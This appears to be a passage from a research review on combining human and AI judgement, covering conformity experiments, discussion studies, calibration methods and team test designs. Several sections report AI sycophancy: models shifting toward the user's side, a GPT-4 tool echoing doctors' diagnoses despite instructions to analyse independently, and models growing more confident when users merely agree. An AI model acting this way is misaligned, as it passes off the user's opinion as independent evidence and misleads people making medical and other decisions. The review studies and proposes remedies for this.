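A person can also consult several AIs and use their agreement as a measure of confidence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people predict incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. Each participant answered 50 questions with advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were decision trees with 70% accuracy, and GPT-4o explained their predictions in words.

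Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. The differences on reoffending were not significant, and five advisers were no better than three on any task.

The next table covers trials with three advisers in which the participant initially disagreed with the majority. It shows how often participants adopted a correct majority's answer and how often they kept their own correct answer against a wrong majority.

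| Task | Adopted correct answer: split panel | Adopted correct answer: unanimous panel | Kept correct answer: split panel | Kept correct answer: unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 90% | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 31% | 54% | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 37% | 59% | 65% | 32% |

People yielded more to a unanimous panel, whether its advice was right or wrong. On reoffending and dating, the share of correct answers they kept fell by 33 percentage points, while the share of errors they corrected rose by only 22 or 23. A unanimous panel deserves more weight than a split one because it is right more often. But all the trees came from one random forest trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared errors. That would make three votes worth less than three independent opinions, by an amount participants had no way to know.

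A single dissenting adviser helped people keep their correct answers. But when five advisers split three to two, advice no longer improved accuracy. In a further experiment with 88 people, Tsuchiya and Baba presented the advisers in a more human-like way, which did not increase conformity on average.

### When discussion helps

A person who can question a model may learn more than they would from its confidence alone. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) compared discussions among people, among models, and between people and models. All participants answered multiple-choice medical questions, discussed them in writing and answered again. The people were medical students in their clinical years.

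To predict which groups would gain, the researchers calculated how much a member could improve by switching to a partner's answer at the confidence levels where the partner is more often right. For a pair, let s_k be the share of questions on which the more accurate member has confidence level k. On those questions, let x_k be that member's accuracy in percent and y_k the partner's. The potential gain in percentage points is

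$$G=\sum_{k:\;y_k>x_k} s_k\,(y_k-x_k)$$

The sum includes only the confidence levels at which the partner is right more often. The potential gain is high if the weaker partner tends to be right when the stronger one has low confidence. For groups of three, the calculation compares a lone dissenter with the majority at each level of the dissenter's confidence.

The table shows this potential gain and the accuracy before and after discussion. For pairs, accuracy is that of the initially better member, and for groups of three, it is that of the majority vote.

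| Group | Potential gain | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.0 points | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Three language models | 0.0 points | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Three students | 2.9 points | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| A student and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.0 points | 76.8% | 82.7% |

The models in the first two rows were Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their confidence, measured by repeated sampling, predicted their accuracy, but a weaker model was not reliably right when a stronger one was unsure. In the mixed pairs, the better member, usually GPT-4 Turbo, had low confidence on 106 of 561 questions. It was right on 24.5% of these, while its partner was right on 67%. This 42.5-point difference on 19% of the questions accounts for the potential gain of 8 points.

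The weaker members of the mixed pairs improved much more, from 52.6% to 81.5%. Average individual accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.2% among students who talked to each other, but only from 76.6% to 77.3% among students who answered again without discussion. This comparison is the strongest evidence that discussion itself helped, because the researchers assigned students to the two conditions at random.

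The evidence for the mixed pairs is weaker. Students chose which questions to discuss, about a third of the total. Their accuracy also rose, from 76.7% to 90.8%, on questions where they saw the model's answer but didn't discuss it. The model might also have improved without a partner. Its confidence counted as low when at most four of ten repeated runs matched its answer in the conversation. Asking it again might have corrected some of these low-confidence answers, but Sheffer and colleagues did not test having the model answer again without discussion.

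The potential gain is also a weak predictor of an individual group's actual gain. Across 56 groups, using it reduced the squared prediction error by 9%. The four settings differed in their questions, language and discussion rules as well as their participants, and the researchers did not assemble any groups to have a high or low potential gain.

### How a person and a model can make each other surer

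The students and the model influenced each other in these conversations. In one exchange, GPT-4 Turbo gave a wrong answer with low confidence and corrected it after the student supplied a rule about prescribing for children. In another, the student had the right answer, but the model gave a wrong one with the highest possible confidence. The student adopted the model's answer and became more confident.

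People and models can both become more confident even when nobody adds evidence. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news articles became more confident after seeing an AI's labels, whether or not those labels matched the reference labels. Their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. When the AI's label was completely different from the reference, people's agreement with the reference fell from 26% to 18%. Tran found that a model's confidence, measured by token probability, rose by an average of 0.14 when the user merely agreed with its answer.

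As in the earlier example, repeated exchanges can make both the person and the model surer, even of the less probable diagnosis. Suppose a doctor is deciding between pneumonia and an embolism, and is 70% sure of pneumonia. The model would have given an embolism 80% on its own, but it adopts her diagnosis with 75% confidence. If she treats this as an independent opinion, she becomes 87.5% sure of pneumonia, although the correct probability, from combining her estimate with the model's original one, is 37%.

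We don't know how strong this loop is in practice, because experiments have mostly measured one side at a time. The studies of people used advice that didn't depend on what the participants said, and most studies of models used scripted users. Sheffer and colleagues let both sides respond freely, but measured the model's confidence only before the discussion. The loop may also depend more on answers than on stated confidence, since Sicilia and colleagues found that models reacted to a user's suggestion almost regardless of how sure the user claimed to be.

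The effect may last beyond a single conversation. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who received no feedback kept much of their altered confidence when they went back to working alone. A doctor who learns the correct diagnosis only days later, or never, could therefore carry confidence she got from the model over to her next patient and report it to the model as her own.

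## Ways to keep or recover an independent estimate from the model

An independent second opinion can add a lot of information when a disease is rare. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83.1% if the errors are unrelated. If the AI has seen the doctor's flag and merely repeats it, the probability stays at 6.5%.

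A team can protect the model's independence before it sees the doctor's opinion, or try to correct for that opinion's influence afterwards. The table lists the main remedies in the order they take effect.

| Remedy | Does it improve calibration? | Does it give the team independent evidence? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model before showing it the person's view | No | Yes, but errors from training remain | An extra request for each case |
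| Adjust the model's confidence for what the user said | Yes | No | Past cases with known answers |
| Read confidence from the model's activations | Yes | No | Past cases and access to the model's internals |
| Fit the team's weights to exposed confidence | Yes, for the team's probability | It corrects for a steady influence | Past cases with the same kind of exposure |
| Give less weight to sources that share errors | Sometimes | It corrects for known overlap | Knowledge of which sources overlap |
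| Train models to state and use confidence | Yes, if training succeeds | No | The ability to train the model |

### Asking the model first

Software can get a private answer from the model by sending it the patient's file in a new conversation that contains nothing from the doctor, then storing the model's answer and confidence. The doctor also records her own answer and confidence before seeing the model's. The team's formula uses these two stored confidences. The doctor and the model can still discuss the case afterwards, in case one of them has missed something.

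An independent estimate is easier to recover from a model than from a person, who can't forget an opinion on request. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight bias, in which people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it. A new conversation with the model doesn't include the doctor's opinion, unless the software carries over memories from earlier chats.

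Telling a model to ignore an opinion it has already seen works much less well. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning, and asked the models which side they would take. The prompts for each dispute differed only in which side they labelled as the user's and which side came first. Changing the label moved the log-odds of supporting a given side by an average of 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. A change of 9.2 would raise a probability from 1% to 99%.

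The researchers then told the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if they didn't know. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 under all three instructions. GPT-4.1's shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them, but the instruction not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party, with a shift of −5.9.

Removing the information within the same conversation also failed. In a related test, the models made decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, from descriptions that mentioned race and gender. The researchers added a version without these details to the conversation and asked the models to consider only that version. GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 7.3 in log-odds from its answers in a conversation that had never mentioned race or gender, compared with 3.9 without any instruction.

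Christian and Mazor also showed the models the verdict of a "blinded" copy, which had judged each dispute without knowing which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. A team should therefore put the blinded copy's answer directly into its weighting formula instead of asking a model that has seen the user's view to pass it on.

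A private answer can still be overconfident or share the doctor's errors. It also takes extra computing time, though usually not much for a single diagnosis.

### Trials that vary who answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of two ways for doctors to work with a customised GPT-4. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The other 43 doctors answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps.

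| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| AI answers first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI improved on conventional resources, but the overall difference between the two was not significant. The trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

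The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently, even when it had received the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues checked whether it did so in 58 cases, half where it had seen those answers and half where it had not. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% where it had not. The researchers decided on this check only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

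Neither order kept both opinions independent, because whoever answered second had seen the first answer. When doctors answered first, their opinions were independent, and the AI's would have been too if the software had sent it the case without the doctor's answer. The trial didn't test this.

Having the model answer first in the same conversation partly protects its estimate from the user's influence. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models agreed with users more often when the user's view was in the first prompt than when it came after the model's answer. This fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models tend to keep an answer displayed as their own. That tendency is also a distortion, so the team should still use the confidence it recorded before revealing the doctor's view.

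### Passing on facts without conclusions

Withholding everything the doctor knows can make the model's answer worse. The models tested by Lopez and colleagues included the correct diagnosis 20 percentage points more often when clinicians' lists contained it. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a news report on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, reports that pooled input from several physicians improved models' rankings of possible diagnoses.

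A doctor can often give the model the facts she has observed without her conclusion. Suppose she has noticed that the patient's left calf is swollen, a possible sign of a blood clot, and the file doesn't mention it. She can add "left calf swollen" to the file and leave out "I think it's an embolism". The model's estimate can then take the swelling into account together with the rest of the file, which matters when the meaning of one finding depends on another.

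Sharing a fact with the model creates a new risk of counting it twice. Suppose the swelling is four times as likely with an embolism as with pneumonia, and is the doctor's only reason for being 80% sure of an embolism. From the file alone, the model gives an embolism 60%. Adding the two in log-odds gives 86%. If the doctor tells the model about the swelling, the model reaches 86% on its own, and adding her 80% would then give 96%. The team can use the swelling through the doctor's confidence or the model's, but should not combine the two as if they were independent.

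The facts a user chooses to give the model can also reveal the user's conclusion. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may mention the patient's fever but forget the leg symptoms. Having her complete a standard list of findings before she makes a diagnosis would reduce this problem. The software could also run the model with and without anything she adds to the list, to measure how much her additions change its confidence.

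### Correcting confidence after exposure

If a model has already seen the user's opinion, a team can still recalibrate its confidence. SyRoUP, the method that Sicilia and colleagues developed, extends Platt scaling, which converts a raw confidence signal z into a probability p. It adds two terms that depend on the type of message u from the user:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha z+\beta+\gamma_u+\delta_u z$$

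A message can contain no suggestion, a suggestion without stated confidence, one with low confidence or one with high confidence. γ raises or lowers the probability for each type of message, and δ changes how strongly the probability depends on the model's own signal. All the values come from past answers marked right or wrong.

The researchers simulated two groups of users for the conversation-forecasting task. Calibrated users were right 20% of the time when they claimed to be 20% sure and 80% of the time when they claimed to be 80% sure. Uncalibrated users were right half the time whatever they claimed. The table shows the Brier skill score. A score of zero means the forecasts were no better than always reporting the average accuracy.

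| Confidence signal | Calibrated users: Platt scaling | Calibrated users: SyRoUP | Uncalibrated users: Platt scaling | Uncalibrated users: SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.6% | 5.0% | −0.1% | 0.2% |
| Verbal rating | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

SyRoUP helped with calibrated users, although even its best score in the table is low. With uncalibrated users, the stated confidence contained no information the formula could use. On the academic questions, the skill score for token probability rose from 2.0% to 13.1% when every suggestion was correct, but only from 4.7% to 4.9% when a quarter were correct. A team would have to refit the formula for users with a different level of skill, as with ordinary Platt scaling.

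MTCal, developed by Zhang and colleagues, is a small neural network that estimates confidence from a language model's activations during a conversation. The language model doesn't change. To train the network, the researchers group past answers by conversation turn and token confidence, then use each group's accuracy as the target. For example, if 60% of the second-turn answers with token confidence between 80% and 90% are correct, the network learns to assign those answers a confidence of 60%.

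The next table shows the calibration error after a persuasive message, first for token confidence and then for MTCal.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.264 → 0.023 | 0.216 → 0.064 | 0.350 → 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.334 → 0.031 | 0.242 → 0.053 | 0.495 → 0.034 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.155 → 0.092 | 0.211 → 0.023 | 0.262 → 0.025 |

MTCal removed most of the miscalibration in eight of the nine combinations. A network trained on trivia questions worked nearly as well on the other two datasets as one trained on those datasets. But MTCal needs access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their commercial models.

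MTCal improves discrimination less than calibration. Its target is the same for every answer in a group, so training doesn't teach the network to separate right answers from wrong ones within the group. For Llama on Natural Questions, MTCal's Brier score over whole conversations was 0.228. Always reporting the average accuracy as the confidence scores 0.25 at worst, so MTCal improved on that baseline by at most 0.022.

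Zhang and colleagues also used MTCal to change the model's answers. Their ConfChat method gives higher scores to words that lead to confident answers, and combines the model's scores during the conversation with its scores for the original question alone. This kept Llama's accuracy relatively stable over several rounds of persuasion. The resulting answer still depends partly on the conversation, so it isn't an independent estimate.

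Neither SyRoUP nor MTCal prevents double counting. Suppose a model always copies its user, who is 80% sure and right 80% of the time. Perfect recalibration gives the model's answers 80% confidence, because they are right that often. If the team then combines the user's 80% and the model's 80% by adding their log-odds, it gets 94%, although the model has added no information. SyRoUP can increase the overlap between the two estimates, because it improves calibration by putting the user's reliability into the model's confidence.

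To combine a model's confidence with a person's, a team needs to know how often the model is right at each level of its confidence, given the person's opinion.

### Weights that allow for shared evidence

A regression can learn this from past cases, but only if the model received the person's opinion the same way in those cases as it will in use. For each case, the team should record both private answers, the model's later answer, all the confidence ratings, the wording of the prompt and the eventual diagnosis. If the private confidence is a separate input, the regression can estimate how much information the model's later confidence adds to it.

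Amin and colleagues provide a formula for removing shared evidence from numerical estimates, such as the length of a hospital stay. In their model, the person and the AI each average a set of equally informative clues. The overlap ω is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. If the person's estimate is H and the AI's is A, the part of the AI's estimate that is independent of the person's is

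$$\tilde A=\frac{A-\omega H}{1-\omega}$$

Suppose a doctor expects a stay of 10 days and a model expects 8, each using the same number of clues, half of them shared. The estimate from the model's independent evidence is (8 − 0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 6 days. This estimate should get a third of the weight of the doctor's, which makes the combined estimate 9 days. A simple average also gives 9, but treating the two original estimates as independent would make the team too confident in the result.

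Ignoring the overlap can also make the combined estimate less accurate than the person's own when the AI has fewer clues than the person. In this model, a person who treats the two estimates as independent still does better than they would alone if no more than half of the AI's clues are shared. If 80% are shared and there is no other information, the AI's estimate helps only if the AI has more than 60% as many clues as the person. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap should stay roughly stable as models improve, if the sources they can learn from don't change. Their argument covers shared information but not the influence of an opinion in the prompt, which varies with wording.

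When several sources give answers, a team can reduce the weight of those that tend to err together. If three copies of a model each estimate an 80% chance of an embolism, adding their log-odds gives 98%. Giving each copy a weight of one third returns the estimate to 80%.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested this kind of weighting on 13 AI agents built from five base models. The largest group, six agents based on Llama 3.2, answered only 43% to 49% of academic questions correctly. An ordinary vote by all 13 agents was right 62.4% of the time. When agents with the same base model shared one vote, accuracy rose to 71.6%. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

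Berti-Equille formed many smaller random teams from the same agents. The weighting improved accuracy on the academic questions in 98% of the teams whose largest group was not the most accurate, but reduced it in 84% of the teams whose largest group was. None of the statistics tested could distinguish these two cases without known answers. Using 20 labelled questions to pick the best single agent gave 80.5% accuracy, higher than any of the voting methods.

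Models can share errors even when they don't share a base model. In a study of rough numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. Counting each family as one vote would therefore have missed much of the overlap between families. Measuring shared errors directly is safer than inferring them from a model's name.

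### Training models to exchange confidence

Another approach is to train models to state their confidence accurately and respond sensibly to others' confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* used reinforcement learning to train two small models this way. The confidence reward was proportional to the logarithm of the stated confidence when an answer was right, and of one minus that confidence when it was wrong. Like the Brier score, this gives the best average result when a model reports the true probability that its answer is right. A second reward, for correct answers during debate, encouraged the models to use others' confidence.

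Five copies of each model then debated for five rounds. The table shows their accuracy averaged over six tests.

| Model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Debate after confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 70.3% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

Debate lowered accuracy before the training and raised it afterward, but the gain over a simple vote was only 1 to 2.5 points. Some of that gain came from learning to combine answers, not from learning about confidence. When the debates started with more varied answers, adding the confidence reward raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, compared with training the models only to choose the best answer. All the debaters were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how the training would affect a debate with a person.

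Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, let different models share calibrated confidence without training them. They paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. If the models still disagreed after their initial answers and two rounds of debate, the more confident model's answer was final. With verbal confidence corrected by Platt scaling, the pairs were right 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points more often than in debates without confidence. The pairs also beat the better model working alone in seven of eight combinations of pair and test.

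Part of this gain may come from how the final answer was chosen, because debates without confidence settled disagreements at random. However, the individual models also gave more correct answers after seeing each other's confidence. None of the comparison methods chose the more confident of two private answers, so the experiment can't show whether the debate was necessary. The researchers also fitted their corrections to initial answers but applied those corrections throughout the debate, where the same confidence may correspond to a different accuracy.

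Even a model that has learned to use a doctor's confidence well will change its own confidence when it sees the doctor's, so the team still needs an answer the model gives without seeing it.

### A test for a team designer

A designer can check a model by giving it the same questions under four conditions, each in a new conversation.

| Condition | What the model sees | What the comparison measures |
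|---|---|---|
| Solo | The question | The model's accuracy and confidence alone |
| Neutral message | The question and a message of similar length without an opinion | The effect of wording |
| Correct view | The question and a person's correct answer | Whether the model accepts good advice |
| Incorrect view | The question and a person's wrong answer | Whether the model resists bad advice |

The wrong answers should be mistakes that the intended users actually make, because random ones may be easier to reject. Each prompt should also be worded in several ways. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used five neutral prompts to find a model's independent judgement before comparing it with the model's reply to the user. If the team will show the model its first answer during real use, the test should do so too.

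The designer measures accuracy, calibration error and AUROC in each condition. Even an ideal model will look miscalibrated if the designer analyses the cases where the user's view is correct separately from those where it is incorrect. If the model knows nothing about a question and adopts the answer of a person who is right 70% of the time, it should report 70% confidence, but its answers will be all right in one condition and all wrong in the other. To test calibration in use, the designer should mix the two conditions in the same proportion as real users are right and wrong.

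The same data can show how much weight the model gives to the person's view. Suppose the person is reliable enough to justify 70% confidence in their answer, or a log-odds of 0.85. The model gives answer A a probability of 78% when the person favours A and 39% when the person favours the only other answer, B. The difference is 1.71 in log-odds. For an ideal model it would be twice 0.85, or 1.70, so this model gives the opinion almost exactly the right weight. If that weight changes greatly between wordings, a fixed correction won't work.

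The last step is to test the team with real users, who first answer the questions alone. The designer applies the chosen rule to the model's private confidence and then to its exposed confidence. Both results should be compared with the better member alone and with a simple average of the user's and the model's private probabilities. On two-option questions, that average always favours the same answer as the maximum-confidence rule, so the designer should compare Brier scores as well as accuracy. The designer should use a separate set of questions to fit any weights and to choose the better member.

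Small tests can miss a useful gain. Suppose the team is right and its better member wrong on 6.5% of questions, and the reverse is true on 3.5%. The team is then three percentage points more accurate, and the designer would need about 860 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
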